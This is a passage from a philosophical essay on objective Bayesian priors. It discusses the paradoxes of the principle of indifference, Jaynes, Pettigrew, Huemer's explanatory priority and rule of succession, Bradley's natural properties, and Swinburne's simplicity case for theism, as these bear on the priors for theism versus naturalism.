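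Schwarz makes the same point with ravens. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and we have seen 100, all black. If every possible colouring of the other 900 is equally probable, the probability that all the ravens are black is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰. Anyone who thinks the observations support the claim that all ravens are black must reject this partition, however natural it looks.

Physics gives another reason for caution about the principle of indifference. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If one lists which particle is in which state, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them. Treating the arrangements as equally probable makes the probability of sharing 1/2. If one lists only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the same reasoning makes the probability 2/3. Photons follow the second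 pattern. Electrons follow a third, in which two particles never share a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known particles follow the first pattern, though most people would probably have thought it the natural one.

Defenders of indifference can reply that the principle concerns what was reasonable to expect before the experiments, and that a reasonable expectation can turn out to be wrong. This reply is fair, but it means we can't infer from a natural partition how the world is likely to be arranged.

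### Jaynes's invariance requirement

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to determine the right variable from the statement of the problem. He required that any change to a problem that leaves our knowledge the same also leave the probabilities the same.

Bertrand's problem doesn't specify the circle's position or size. So if someone tosses long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it, the answer should stay the same when the circle is slightly further left or slightly larger. Of the three ways to calculate the probability, only the one that treats all distances between the chord and the centre as equally likely meets this requirement. Jaynes's answer is therefore 1/2.

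A similar argument supports a prediction by the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon. If one drops a needle onto a floor marked with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart, indifference about the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line gives it a probability of 1/π, or about 0.32, of crossing a line. Experiments have agreed closely with this. Van Fraassen shows that one could instead spread probability uniformly over the distance between the needle's ends, measured at right angles to the lines, which gives 1/4. But this distribution would not remain uniform if someone rotated the lines, so Jaynes's requirement rules it out.

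The requirement partly solves the cube problem too. If it makes no difference whether we measure in feet or centimetres, equal ratios should have equal probabilities, so a side between 1 and 2 units is as probable as a side between 2 and 4. For cubes with sides between 1 and 3 units, the probability that a side is under 2 is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The probability that a face is under 4 square units, given that it is between 1 and 9, is log 4 / log 9, which is the same number, and the calculation for volume gives the same result.

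But this does not work for a factory whose cubes can have sides of any length down to 0. A side between 1/2 foot and 1 foot would be as probable as one between 1/4 foot and 1/2 foot, or between 1/8 foot and 1/4 foot, and so on. These infinitely many equal probabilities can't sum to 1.

The philosopher Peter Milne found a case in which the rule gives conflicting answers even without such a range. A glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each, and we want the probability that at least 5 are water. Water makes up between 0.1 and 0.9 of the total, and assigning equal probabilities to equal ratios gives 0.27. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/9 and 9, and applying the same rule to that ratio gives 0.5.

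Van Fraassen reports that Jaynes accepted that the wine and water problem remains ambiguous. Jaynes also granted that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior unless one specifies which changes would leave the problem the same. Van Fraassen concludes that Jaynes's method depends on assumptions that may not fit the physical situation, so its successes are not predictions from pure thought.

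Jaynes's requirement therefore gives definite answers when people know which features of a problem don't matter, such as the position of a circle on a floor. It is much less clear which changes to a description of all of reality would leave the question of naturalism the same.

### Accuracy and risk

More recent defences of the principle start from accuracy. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people without evidence should avoid the risk of being very inaccurate by choosing the credences whose worst possible error is smallest.

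In Schwarz's murder case, a person who gives each suspect a credence of 1/3 has a total squared error of 0.67, whoever did it. Someone who gives the gardener 0.5 and the others 0.25 each has an error of 0.375 if the gardener is guilty, but 0.875 if the butler or the cook is. Any uneven credences have a worst-case error above 0.67, so a cautious person chooses even ones.

This argument assumes extreme caution, but not that the amount of reason a person has is a quantity or that the suspects are equally likely. A less cautious person, who cared more about being very accurate if they turned out to be right, could reasonably choose uneven credences. Pettigrew has since allowed a range of attitudes to risk, and therefore a range of rational priors.

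The argument also assumes a particular partition. If one measures only the error of the credences in "the gardener did it" and "the gardener didn't do it", the safest credence in his guilt is 1/2. Accuracy may be a reason for treating the members of a partition equally, but it doesn't show which partition to use.

### Deriving indifference from known chances

In *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015) try to derive indifference from the Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match known chances. Many critics of indifference accept this rule. Hawthorne and colleagues use the example of two medical-style tests, an a-test and an f-test, each either positive or negative. A person who knows only that the a-test has a 0.8 chance of being positive should have credence 0.8 that it will be.

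Hawthorne and colleagues make two further claims:

- Learning that the f-test is positive should leave this credence at 0.8, because nothing links the two tests.
- Learning only that the two tests have the same result should also leave it at 0.8, because the person knows nothing about the f-test.

Let *f* be the person's credence that the f-test is positive. By the first claim, their credence that both tests are positive is 0.8*f*, and their credence that both are negative is 0.2(1 − *f*). If they learn that the results match, their credence in a positive a-test becomes

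$$\frac{0.8f}{0.8f + 0.2(1 - f)}$$

By the second claim, this must equal 0.8, and the only solution is *f* = 0.5. So if the person knows nothing about an f-test, they must give it a probability of exactly 1/2. Hawthorne and colleagues conclude that Bayesians can't consistently accept the Principal Principle and reject indifference, and so must accept both or become radical subjectivists.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. If the person starts with a credence of 0.9 in a positive f-test, learning that the results match should raise their credence in a positive a-test from 0.8 to 0.97. If they start at 0.1, learning this should lower it to 0.31. The match leaves it at 0.8 only if their credence in a positive f-test was 0.5, so a subjectivist can say that the claim assumes what it is meant to prove.

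Hawthorne and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that whether information overrides a known chance must depend on the information itself, not on a person's arbitrary starting credences. Otherwise, any mismatch between a credence and a known chance would count as an exception to the Principal Principle, and the principle would require nothing.

Pettigrew replies in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* that we can define precisely when information leaves a known chance in force without mentioning anyone's credences. It does so if the information is irrelevant to the event under every possible assignment of chances. By this standard the second claim is false, because the two tests can be independent under an assignment of chances while a match is still relevant to the a-test.

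He also gives a counterexample to the conclusion. Before any evidence, the chance that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour could be anything from 0 to 1. A person who thinks low chances are more likely could have a credence of 0.3 that it will decay. If they learned the chance, they would still set their credence equal to it, so they obey the Principal Principle without being indifferent.

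Pettigrew's objection seems correct. His standard avoids the triviality that Hawthorne and colleagues feared, and it doesn't require anyone to start at 1/2. The result also doesn't depend on the chance being 0.8, since any chance strictly between 0 and 1 leads to *f* = 0.5. Gyenis and Wronski (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, show that the same conclusion follows without anything resembling the Principal Principle. Landes, in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, has since defended the original argument's assumptions and suggested a response to Pettigrew.

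Even if the derivation succeeded, it would apply only to simple claims. Hawthorne and colleagues exclude logically complex claims, because giving each of four incompatible combinations a probability of 1/2 would make their probabilities add up to 2. To get a prior for naturalism this way, one would first have to show that "naturalism is true" is a simple claim.

Gallow argues that the two principles actually conflict. Suppose that a person considers only whether some event A will happen and whether its chance is 1/3. There are four possibilities, and indifference gives each a probability of 1/4:

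| | Chance of A is 1/3 | Chance of A is not 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A doesn't happen | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Given that the chance is 1/3, the person's credence in A is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2, but the Principal Principle requires 1/3. Gallow shows that the conflict remains when one adds more claims and when the chance can take any value from 0 to 1.

A defender of indifference could avoid this conflict by first dividing probability evenly among the possible chances, then using each chance to determine A's probability. This treats the chance as more basic than the event, as Huemer's Explanatory Priority Proviso does. The defender would need a reason to start with chances, and a similar reason to choose between length and volume. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how Huemer's rule applies to the cube factory and suggests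 that it may help with only some of the paradoxes.

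## Huemer's repair of the principle of indifference

Huemer responds to the paradoxes by arguing that some descriptions of a situation are more basic than others. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, he proposes that where some facts explain others, people should spread probability evenly over the explanatory facts and derive the other probabilities from those. He calls this rule the Explanatory Priority Proviso and uses it mainly to show why past observations support predictions. If it worked in general, Ruth and Omar would at least know which alternatives to treat as equally probable.

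### Explanatory priority

One fact is explanatorily prior to another if it is the right sort of fact to help explain it. Switching on a kettle can explain why the water boiled, but the boiling can't explain why someone switched the kettle on. Huemer describes five kinds of explanatory priority:

- Causal: a cause is prior to its effects.
- Temporal: an earlier state is prior to a later one. Huemer also treats eternal or timeless facts as prior to events at particular times.
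- Part to whole: the features and arrangement of an object's parts are prior to the features of the object.
- In virtue of: if a shirt is red in virtue of being scarlet, its being scarlet is prior to its being red.
- Supervenience: one set of facts supervenes on another if it could not differ unless the other did. Something is a chair because of how its particles are arranged, so the facts about the particles are prior.

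Huemer may list more kinds of priority than he needs. Climenhaga, whose account of basic probabilities generalises Huemer's rule, suggests that causal and metaphysical priority may be the only direct kinds. Priority is also only one part of explanation. A falling barometer precedes a storm and makes one more probable, but it doesn't explain the storm, because falling air pressure explains both.

Suppose there are two ways to divide up the possibilities, and the alternatives in one are explanatorily prior to those in the other. Under the proviso, a person should give equal probabilities to the explanatorily prior alternatives. If the possibilities form a continuous range, the person should spread probability evenly over the quantity that explains the others.

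### The lamp, the brain and the journey

In Huemer's simplest example, a lamp is either on or off, and somebody has drawn a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green ones. If the marble was red, the person made sure the lamp was on. If the marble was blue or green, the person made sure it was off. How probable is it that the lamp is on?

Someone who starts with the lamp will give it a probability of 1/2 of being on. Red then also has a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/4 each for blue and green. Someone who starts with the marble will give each colour 1/3, so the lamp has a probability of 1/3 of being on. The draw settled the state of the lamp, so the proviso supports 1/3. This is clearly the better answer, since what somebody later did with a lamp shouldn't make red twice as probable as blue.

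In the second example, scientists have created a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states. Of these, 100,000 are painful overall, 50,000 are pleasant, and the rest are neither. If pain, pleasure and neutrality are equally probable, the probability of pain is 1/3. If the physical states are equally probable, it is 100,000 divided by 4 million, or 0.025. Huemer's answer is 0.025, because the physical state determines what the brain feels.

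The third example is Sue's journey, which Huemer had used to show how hard the paradoxes are. Sue drove 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If all durations are equally probable, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But if all speeds are equally probable, it is 2/3, because she must have averaged more than 66.7 miles per hour, and those speeds make up two thirds of the range. Over a fixed distance, the car's speed causes the trip's duration, so Huemer treats speeds as equally probable and chooses 2/3.

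One could object that speed is defined as distance divided by time, which seems to make time more basic. Huemer replies that the proviso concerns what depends on what in the world, not the order in which people acquire concepts. Two people with the same information could acquire the concepts in different orders, and he cites Jean Piaget's claim that children grasp speed before duration. The brain example supports him. Pain is much more familiar than any of the 4 million brain states, but that is no reason to start with pain.

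The journey example is even less clear than the lamp example, because Huemer doesn't say why Sue drove as fast as she did. If she had an appointment and adjusted her speed to arrive on time, the available time explains her speed, and the answer is 1/2 again.

### The probability of the next case

Huemer's main application is to a process that produces either A or B on every occasion. If the first *i* results are all A, what is the probability that the next one will be A?

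If all sequences of results are equally probable, the answer is 1/2, however long the run has been. An inductive sceptic, who thinks that past cases are no evidence about future ones, would assign probabilities this way.

The last section's alternative treats every proportion of A's as equally probable, which makes a long run of A's good evidence. But Smithson points out that sequences seem explanatorily prior to proportions. If half the results are A, that is because of what happened on each occasion. So the proviso seems at first to help the sceptic.

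Huemer's answer is to look for something more basic than either. The process has some objective chance, *c*, of producing A on each occasion, and this chance helps to explain the results. He therefore spreads probability evenly over all values of *c* from 0 to 1. If the chance is *c*, a run of *i* A's has a probability of *c*ⁱ, and credences should match known chances. The probability of the run is the average of *c*ⁱ over all the possible chances:

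$$P(\text{first } i \text{ results are A}) = \int_0^1 c^i \, dc = \frac{1}{i+1}$$

For a run of *i* + 1 it is 1/(*i* + 2). The probability of another A after *i* A's in a row is therefore

$$\frac{1/(i+2)}{1/(i+1)} = \frac{i+1}{i+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 98 A's in a row, the probability of another is 99 per cent. A run of 98 A's has a probability of about 0.37 if the chance of A is 0.99, but about 3 in 10³⁰ if the chance is 0.5. Seeing the run therefore makes high chances of A much more probable than low ones, which makes another A probable. Huemer thinks this reasoning is at least very close to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whatever hypothesis would best explain the evidence.

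Carnap could not justify a particular value of λ, and the derivation gives a reason for one. With *k* possible outcomes instead of two, an even spread over their chances gives Carnap's formula with λ equal to *k*. But the result depends on how one counts the outcomes. After ten white balls, the probability of another is 11/12, or 0.92, if the possible outcomes are white and not white. If they are white, black and red, it is 11/13, or 0.85. Huemer assumes that the person knows what the possible outcomes are and nothing else relevant about them, an assumption that is easier to satisfy with a stipulated process than with a real one.

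### Why chances must govern events

The derivation works only if chances help to explain what happens. Huemer says they do if laws of nature are timeless facts that govern events, because the laws and standing conditions then fix the chances before any particular result occurs.

Many philosophers reject this picture of laws. Humeans about laws, such as David Lewis, hold that the world consists fundamentally of particular events, and that laws and chances only summarise the patterns in them, as a batting average summarises a cricketer's scores without producing them. Since particular events are the most basic facts on this view, a Humean who applies the proviso must treat all sequences of events as equally probable, which gives the sceptic's distribution. Huemer counts this as a reason to reject Humean views of laws.

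Humeans tend not to worry about this kind of argument, because they think everyone has a problem with induction. Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, disagrees with them but leaves the probabilistic argument aside. A Humean could reply to that argument that most of the governing laws there might have been would also produce a chaotic future. Bhogal relies instead on the principle that we shouldn't expect a coincidence to continue. Between 2000 and 2009, for example, Americans' cheese consumption closely tracked the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets. Nobody should expect the match to last, because nothing explains it. If Humeans must treat all regularities as unexplained, it seems they shouldn't expect any of nature's regularities to last either, though many Humeans will deny that their regularities lack explanations.

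Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, shows that indifference conflicts with known chances for anyone who believes in governing chances, which are independent of what actually happens. Huemer avoids the conflict by being indifferent only about the chances, but Gallow asks why people may trust chances from the start if they may not also trust that nature is uniform or that witnesses are reliable. Explanatory priority gives Huemer a reason to begin with chances, but it doesn't justify the further a priori constraint that credences should match them.

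### Strict laws

If we spread probability evenly over the possible chances of A, no amount of evidence can support a law without exceptions. The probability that the chance of A is exactly 1 is 0, since 1 is a single point in a continuous range, and conditionalizing can't raise a probability of 0. After 98 A's, the probability that the next 99 results will also be A is only 1/2, and the probability that an infinite series of future results will all be A is 0.

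Huemer thinks that scientists who had seen enough A's in varied enough circumstances would reasonably conclude that a strict law was at work. His solution, based on an argument of Michael Tooley's, is that a strict law is different in kind from a law that gives A a chance of 1. If a dart with an infinitely sharp point lands at random on a board, it hits some point, even though each point had a probability of 0 of being hit. Similarly, a process with a chance of 1 of producing A could fail to do so five times in infinitely many trials, whereas a strict law requiring A would rule out any failure.

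Huemer therefore gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the result is determined, and divides this equally between "A must happen" and "A can't happen". He spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the possible chances. For any run of at least one A, the new figures are

$$P(\text{A must happen} \mid i \text{ A's}) = \frac{\frac14}{\frac14 + \frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{i+1}} = \frac{i+1}{i+3}$$

$$P(\text{next is A} \mid i \text{ A's}) = \frac{(i+1)(i+4)}{(i+2)(i+3)}$$

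The table compares the three distributions.

| A's in a row | Next is A, all sequences equal | Next is A, all chances equal | Next is A, strict laws allowed | Strict law requiring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 97 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |

After 97 A's, the probability of a strict law is 98 per cent, which seems reasonable. But after a single A, the probability of another is already 83 per cent, which Huemer himself finds scarcely believable. One A rules out the law against A, and the probability of the law requiring A rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The other 1/2 goes to hypotheses about chances, which give another A a probability of 2/3.

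Huemer suggests two ways to reduce the figure. One is to recognise that a result can be determined without the process alone determining it. The laws of physics might settle how every coin lands, yet tossing a coin doesn't guarantee heads. The other is to add a third alternative, that no laws govern the process, and perhaps treat its results like tosses of a fair coin. If each alternative has a probability of 1/3, one A makes another 72 per cent probable, and 97 A's still make the strict law about 98 per cent probable. The correction is sensible, but he reached it after judging 83 per cent too high. His intuitions about results are guiding the choice of partition, but people don't share such intuitions about naturalism.

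### When nobody knows the most basic level

People often don't know what the most basic alternatives are. A chemist might spread probability over possible arrangements of atoms and later learn that atoms have parts. Huemer says people should use the most basic level they are aware of. When they discover a deeper one, they should adopt the credences they would have had if they had known of it from the start.

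This revision isn't conditionalization, because the chemist had no earlier credences about the parts of atoms to update. Huemer compares it to proving a theorem, which should raise a person's credence in the theorem to 1 without any new observation. The comparison is fair, because Bayesians already need some account of how people correct for this kind of limitation.

The larger difficulty is that the answer at one level may be a poor guide to the answer at the next. In Sue's case, engine power helps to explain speed, and at high speeds the power a car needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. If all possible values of power are equally probable, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is about 0.80, compared with 0.67 if all speeds are equally probable and 0.5 if all durations are. The figures need not converge at deeper levels, so someone who knows that there may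 be further levels has little reason to think that the current figure is close to the right one.

People may also disagree about which level is basic. According to Smithson, the published version of Huemer's paper discusses a correlation between emotions and political beliefs. The emotions might cause the beliefs, the beliefs might cause the emotions, or the correlation might be a coincidence. Huemer starts from the psychological laws, which are prior to anyone's state of mind, and gives each of these three theories a probability of 1/3. One then applies indifference again within each theory.

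Suppose, to simplify, that there are two possible emotions and three possible beliefs, and that anger always accompanies the first belief. If emotions come first, or if the correlation is a coincidence, anger has a probability of 1/2. If beliefs come first, it has a probability of 1/3. The average over these three theories is 4/9, or about 0.44. The method gives a definite answer even if we don't know which theory is true, but the answer depends on which theories we include. Adding a fourth theory, that something else causes both, would change it.

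### When neither description is more basic

When neither of two descriptions explains the other, Huemer says that the probabilities may be indeterminate or that a further principle may be needed to find them.

This could affect the rule of succession itself. A process's tendency to produce A can be measured by its chance of producing A or by other quantities that carry the same information, and a distribution that is even over one is uneven over another. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, which is even over a different measure of this tendency. It gives the next A a probability of (*i* + 1/2)/(*i* + 1), which is 0.75 after one A, where Laplace's rule gives 0.67. After 98 A's the two figures are 0.995 and 0.99. Huemer could say that laws fix the chance itself, but it is hard to see what would make this true. In Carnap's terms, the Jeffreys prior corresponds to a λ of 1 and Laplace's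 rule to a λ of 2.

The disagreement hardly matters after a long run of results, but it matters more when the evidence is limited and people must rely on their priors.

### Smithson's case for scepticism

The derivation assumes that the chance of A stays the same over time, and a sceptic about induction has no reason to grant this. According to Smithson, Huemer answers in the published paper that a small probability of a stable chance is enough. If the probability that the chance is stable is 1 per cent, and otherwise the results are like tosses of a fair coin, then the probability of another A is about 0.70 after 10 A's and about 0.95 after 20. A fair coin is so unlikely to produce 20 A's in a row that the stable chance soon becomes the more probable hypothesis.

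Smithson objects that no sensible sceptic would accept these alternatives. Sceptics grant that the past has been regular and ask why the future should be regular too. Their hypothesis is that the chance of A was stable until now and will be 0 from now on. This predicts the past A's exactly as well as a permanently stable chance does, so the evidence can't favour either. If the two have equal priors, the probability of another A approaches 1/2 as the run gets longer.

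This version of the objection has a weakness, because "now" refers to a different moment after each result. A change after the tenth result and a change after the eleventh are rival hypotheses, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If a permanently stable chance has a prior of 0.1, at most nine such changes can have priors that high. The sceptic can therefore give a change the same prior that Huemer gives stability for a few lengths of run, but not for all of them.

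Smithson's other version avoids this weakness by treating every possible way for the chance to vary over time as equally probable, with a constant chance as just one of infinitely many patterns. Past chances are then no guide to the next one. However many A's one has seen, the next chance is as likely to be below 1/2 as above it, and the probability of another A is 1/2.

Huemer's division into "stable" and "not stable" looks arbitrary by comparison. Smithson likens it to dividing playing cards into "the three of clubs" and "any other card". One side contains far more specific possibilities than the other, so giving them equal probabilities would go against the spirit of indifference. The proviso doesn't favor Huemer's division, since both partitions describe the same level, that of the possible laws of chance.

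Smithson allows that a defender of induction could treat a constant chance as different in kind from a varying one, much as Huemer treats a strict law as different in kind from a chance of 1. But the defender would have to explain why that difference matters to the priors. A natural answer is that a constant chance is simpler, but this adds a new principle. I think the objection succeeds against the claim that indifference and explanatory priority alone justify induction.

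Smithson also doubts that indifference can settle what kind of laws there are. Huemer gives 1/3 each to strict, chancy and Humean laws. But one could instead start by dividing laws into Humean and non-Humean, which gives Humean laws 1/2 and the other two kinds 1/4 each. If Humean laws lead to the sceptic's distribution, then after one A, another is 72 per cent probable on Huemer's division and 67 per cent on the other. After 10 A's, it is about 99 per cent probable on both. One could look for a fairer partition by listing every specific law, but there are more chancy laws than strict ones, because a chance can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas a strict law only allows or forbids. On one natural measure, chancy laws would then get all the probability for that reason alone, and Smithson says this is surely no way to settle a dispute about the nature of laws.

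### Bradley's natural properties

Darren Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, offers a different source of objective priors. (He is not the Bradley who defends imprecise credences.) He uses the idea of perfectly natural properties, the fundamental properties on which everything else depends. The most plausible examples are the properties of fundamental physics. Bradley argues that hypotheses should get higher priors if they say that things are uniform in their natural properties.

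The simplest way to apply the idea is to describe each hypothesis using only natural properties and compare the lengths of the descriptions. Suppose green and blue are perfectly natural, and there are only two emeralds. "Both are green" is shorter than "the first is green and the second is blue". We could shorten the latter to "both are grue", but grue isn't a natural property, so that version doesn't count.

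| Possibility | All equal | Bradley |
|---|---|---|
| Both green | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| First green, second blue | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| First blue, second green | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both blue | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Second green, given that the first is** | **1/2** | **2/3** |

On Bradley's distribution, one green emerald is evidence that the other is green. A Humean can accept this distribution too, because it doesn't require laws that govern events.

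Bradley also argues that Huemer's rule already depends on natural properties. In the brain example, moving from pain to physical states is moving to more natural properties. Huemer's treatment of induction depends on naturalness too, since someone could spread probability evenly over the chance that emeralds are grue. After 98 green emeralds, all observed early enough to count as grue, this person would be 99 per cent confident that the next one is grue and therefore blue. Huemer excludes words like "grue" at the start by limiting himself to favourable cases, but the proviso includes no reason why cases involving them are unfavourable.

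A drawback of Bradley's proposal is that its central principle has no further justification. Bradley treats favouring natural properties as part of what it is to be rational, and supports this with examples. One is jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but differ in their fundamental properties. Philosophers who discuss jade aren't inclined to generalise from one mineral to the other on the basis of appearance.

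Bradley is also less confident about puzzles of quantity. For a factory that makes squares, Bradley finds it plausible that length is more basic than area, because a square's area depends on its sides. But Bradley adds that this is far from certain and that rationality may allow a range of priors. One could instead argue that an object's size depends on how much material it contains, which would make volume basic for a cube.

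Bradley's priors are also relative to a set of fundamental properties, and the proposal doesn't show how to compare worlds whose fundamental properties are entirely different, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one. This limit matters more for Ruth and Omar, because if theism and naturalism disagree about what is fundamental, the proposal gives neither view a prior.

### Is the repair circular?

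Huemer uses governing laws to defend induction, and he also argues for governing laws from the reasonableness of induction. Offering both arguments to a sceptic would be circular.

Bhogal distinguishes convincing a sceptic from building a coherent theory, attractive by one's own standards, on which knowledge is possible. The circularity prevents the first but not the second. Most people are more confident that past experience is a guide to the future than in any theory of laws, so they can reasonably prefer a theory of laws that fits this conviction. Huemer argued in the same way when he inferred from the chemistry of water that some coherent priors are irrational.

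Independent support for governing laws would be better. Hildebrand argues in *Empiricism, Natural Regularity, and Necessity* that there are excellent empirical reasons to accept them. But an inference from observed regularities to governing laws goes beyond the observations, so by Huemer's own argument it relies on priors for the rival theories. Bhogal reports a similar point by Helen Beebee. Even if some kind of necessity explains why every F so far has been G, a sceptic can ask why the best explanation is a necessity that holds forever, when one that has held so far would explain the same observations.

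We don't need to be certain about the metaphysics, however. The calculation for a stable chance also works for governing laws in general. Someone who gives only 1 per cent probability to laws with stable chances, and treats every other possibility like a fair coin, will still be about 95 per cent confident of another A after seeing 20 As in a row. Repeated observations therefore make up for a great deal of doubt about the nature of laws, unless the sceptic's hypothesis of a sudden change gets a comparable prior.

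That help isn't available for theism and naturalism, because nobody can observe a long run of universes. The two views also disagree about what is explanatorily basic, since theists hold that a mind explains the physical world. Ruth and Omar would have to agree on a neutral list of basic alternatives before the proviso could give them a prior, but what belongs on the list is part of their dispute.

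## Simplicity as a source of priors for theism and naturalism

Ruth and Omar could also try to judge each view by its own content, without first agreeing on what is basic. Scientists do something similar when they choose between theories. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists prefer a simple one to a winding one. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, argues that this preference must reflect a difference in priors, because both curves fit the data equally well. Swinburne extends the preference to whole world views and concludes that theism is the simplest explanation of the universe.

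### Swinburne's criteria

Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, lists four things that make a hypothesis probable:

- The evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true and improbable if it is false.
- The hypothesis fits the background evidence, meaning what we have learned about matters outside its subject.
- The hypothesis is simple.
- The hypothesis has small scope, so that it tells us little about the world and risks little error.

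Almost nothing lies outside the scope of a theory of everything, so it has no background evidence to fit. Swinburne also treats theism and its rivals as equal in scope, since each is meant to explain why there is a universe like ours. Simplicity alone then determines which has the higher prior.

The claim about scope is questionable. "Some mind made the universe" and "a perfectly good, all-powerful person made the universe" concern the same subject, but the second is more specific and so more likely to be false.

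For Swinburne, a simple theory involves few things, few kinds of things, few properties and few kinds of properties. Its properties are ones we can readily observe or experience, and the mathematical relations between them are simple. One piece of mathematics is simpler than another if we can understand it without the other but not vice versa. For example, we can understand 4 without 5, but we understand 5 only as 4 + 1. Swinburne also prefers an inverse-square law of gravity to one with an exponent of 2.00000000001, even if no measurement could distinguish them.

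### A God of limitless power

Swinburne then asks which first cause of the universe would be simplest. He argues that one God is simpler than several. Any person must live for some time and have some power, some true beliefs and some choice. A limited person would have a particular lifespan and a particular amount of power, whereas the simplest person would have no limits except those of logic.

Swinburne derives God's other attributes from unlimited power. To choose among all possible actions, God must know every necessary truth and everything about the past. God is also perfectly free, meaning that only desires that come from reasons influence God. Such a being knows what is good and has no temptation to do anything else, so it is perfectly good. God therefore has one essential property, everlasting omnipotence, since perfect freedom counts as the absence of a property. Poston (2020), in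 *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, condenses the hypothesis to a single being of "pure limitless intentional power".

The derivation of goodness assumes that anyone who believes an action is good has some desire to do it. If a person could know what is good without caring about it, perfect goodness would be a further claim, and theism would be less simple.

Swinburne argues that physical first causes are more complicated than God. A compressed chunk of matter has parts. A single particle would need a precise mass, charge and set of tendencies to produce a universe with conscious beings in it. We could imagine a particle with only the power to produce a good universe, but it would need a second power to stop other things from causing harm, which God's omnipotence already includes.

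Swinburne also says that an absence is always simpler than a presence, and a naturalist could use this to argue that a theory without God is simpler. Miller replies in *The intrinsic probability of theism* that a theory with nothing in it explains nothing, so every serious rival must include at least one thing. The comparison then depends on whether we count gods or unexplained things. Theists believe in one god and naturalists in none, but theists leave only one thing unexplained, while naturalists may leave one or very many, depending on the physics.

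### What probability theory alone requires

The only uncontroversial part of this subject is that each further doctrine lowers a theory's probability unless the earlier ones already guarantee it. So "a god exists and there is an afterlife" can't be more probable than "a god exists".

This rule only lets us compare a theory with its own weaker consequences. Neither theism nor naturalism entails the other, so the rule can't rank them.

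To rank the prior probabilities of theism and naturalism by simplicity, we need the further claim that theories with fewer things, kinds or terms are more likely to be true. Miller reports that philosophers widely accept a preference for fewer kinds, but that a preference for fewer things of the same kind is more controversial. Scientists, for example, readily accept billions of atoms that nobody will ever detect.

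### When parsimony is evidence

*When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) asks why a theory that posits fewer things should be more likely to be true, and whether the reason applies to philosophy as well as science.

Suppose your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment. A power failure is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash. Now suppose you left both on, went away for six months and came home to find both off. A power failure is still the simpler explanation, but two separate breakdowns are now more probable, because power failures are short and one would have to be happening just as you arrived.

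Huemer thinks simplicity is irrelevant in the second case. It mattered in the first only because a power failure had to stop both devices at once, whereas separate breakdowns could have happened at any two times. He generalizes this into what he considers the most promising account of parsimony, that a simple theory usually fits fewer possible observations and so gives each of them a higher probability. For example, a theory that allows two equally likely results gives each a probability of 1/2, while one that allows four gives each 1/4.

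On this account a simple theory's advantage comes from evidence, so the account doesn't give simple theories a higher intrinsic probability. It is also unclear which world view the account would favour, because theists can adjust their view of God's purposes to fit what people observe, and naturalists can do the same with their view of the laws of nature.

Huemer discusses two accounts that do concern priors. One starts from the fact that complexity has a minimum but no maximum. The probabilities of infinitely many levels of complexity must sum to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards 0. The number of gods, for example, could be zero, one, two and so on. If a larger number is never more probable than a smaller one, the probability of exactly one god can't exceed 1/2, but many distributions fit this pattern.

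| Number of gods | Probability halves at each step | Probability falls by a tenth at each step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Two | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| More than two | 0.125 | 0.729 |

Both distributions make zero gods more probable than one, by a factor of 2 in the first but only 1.1 in the second. Huemer adds that a distribution that peaks at some middle number is also mathematically possible, although such a peak would look arbitrary.

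Darren Bradley, who proposed the constraint based on natural properties, applies the same reasoning to scepticism in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism* (2021). He considers worlds with no simulated universe, with one, with a simulation inside a simulation, and so on. The ordinary world is more probable than any particular kind of simulation, but all the kinds together may still be more probable than it. He concludes that the argument gives a ranking but little quantitative support.

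The other account says that complex theories are more numerous. If simple and complex theories each get half the probability, and there are three simple theories and five complex ones, each simple theory gets 1/6 and each complex one 1/10. But the result depends on how we group the theories. Huemer's example is physicalism, the view that minds are ultimately physical, and dualism, the view that they are not. Physicalism is one of three theories with a single basic kind of state, while dualism is the only one with two. If each group gets half the probability, physicalism gets 1/6 and dualism 1/2, the reverse of what defenders of parsimony want. Huemer thinks this grouping is too arbitrary to support any definite probability.

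A final argument for preferring simple theories is that scientists who do so have been very successful. Philosophers have no comparable record, so Huemer doubts that the argument extends to them. He concludes that appeals to parsimony in philosophy typically carry no evidential weight.

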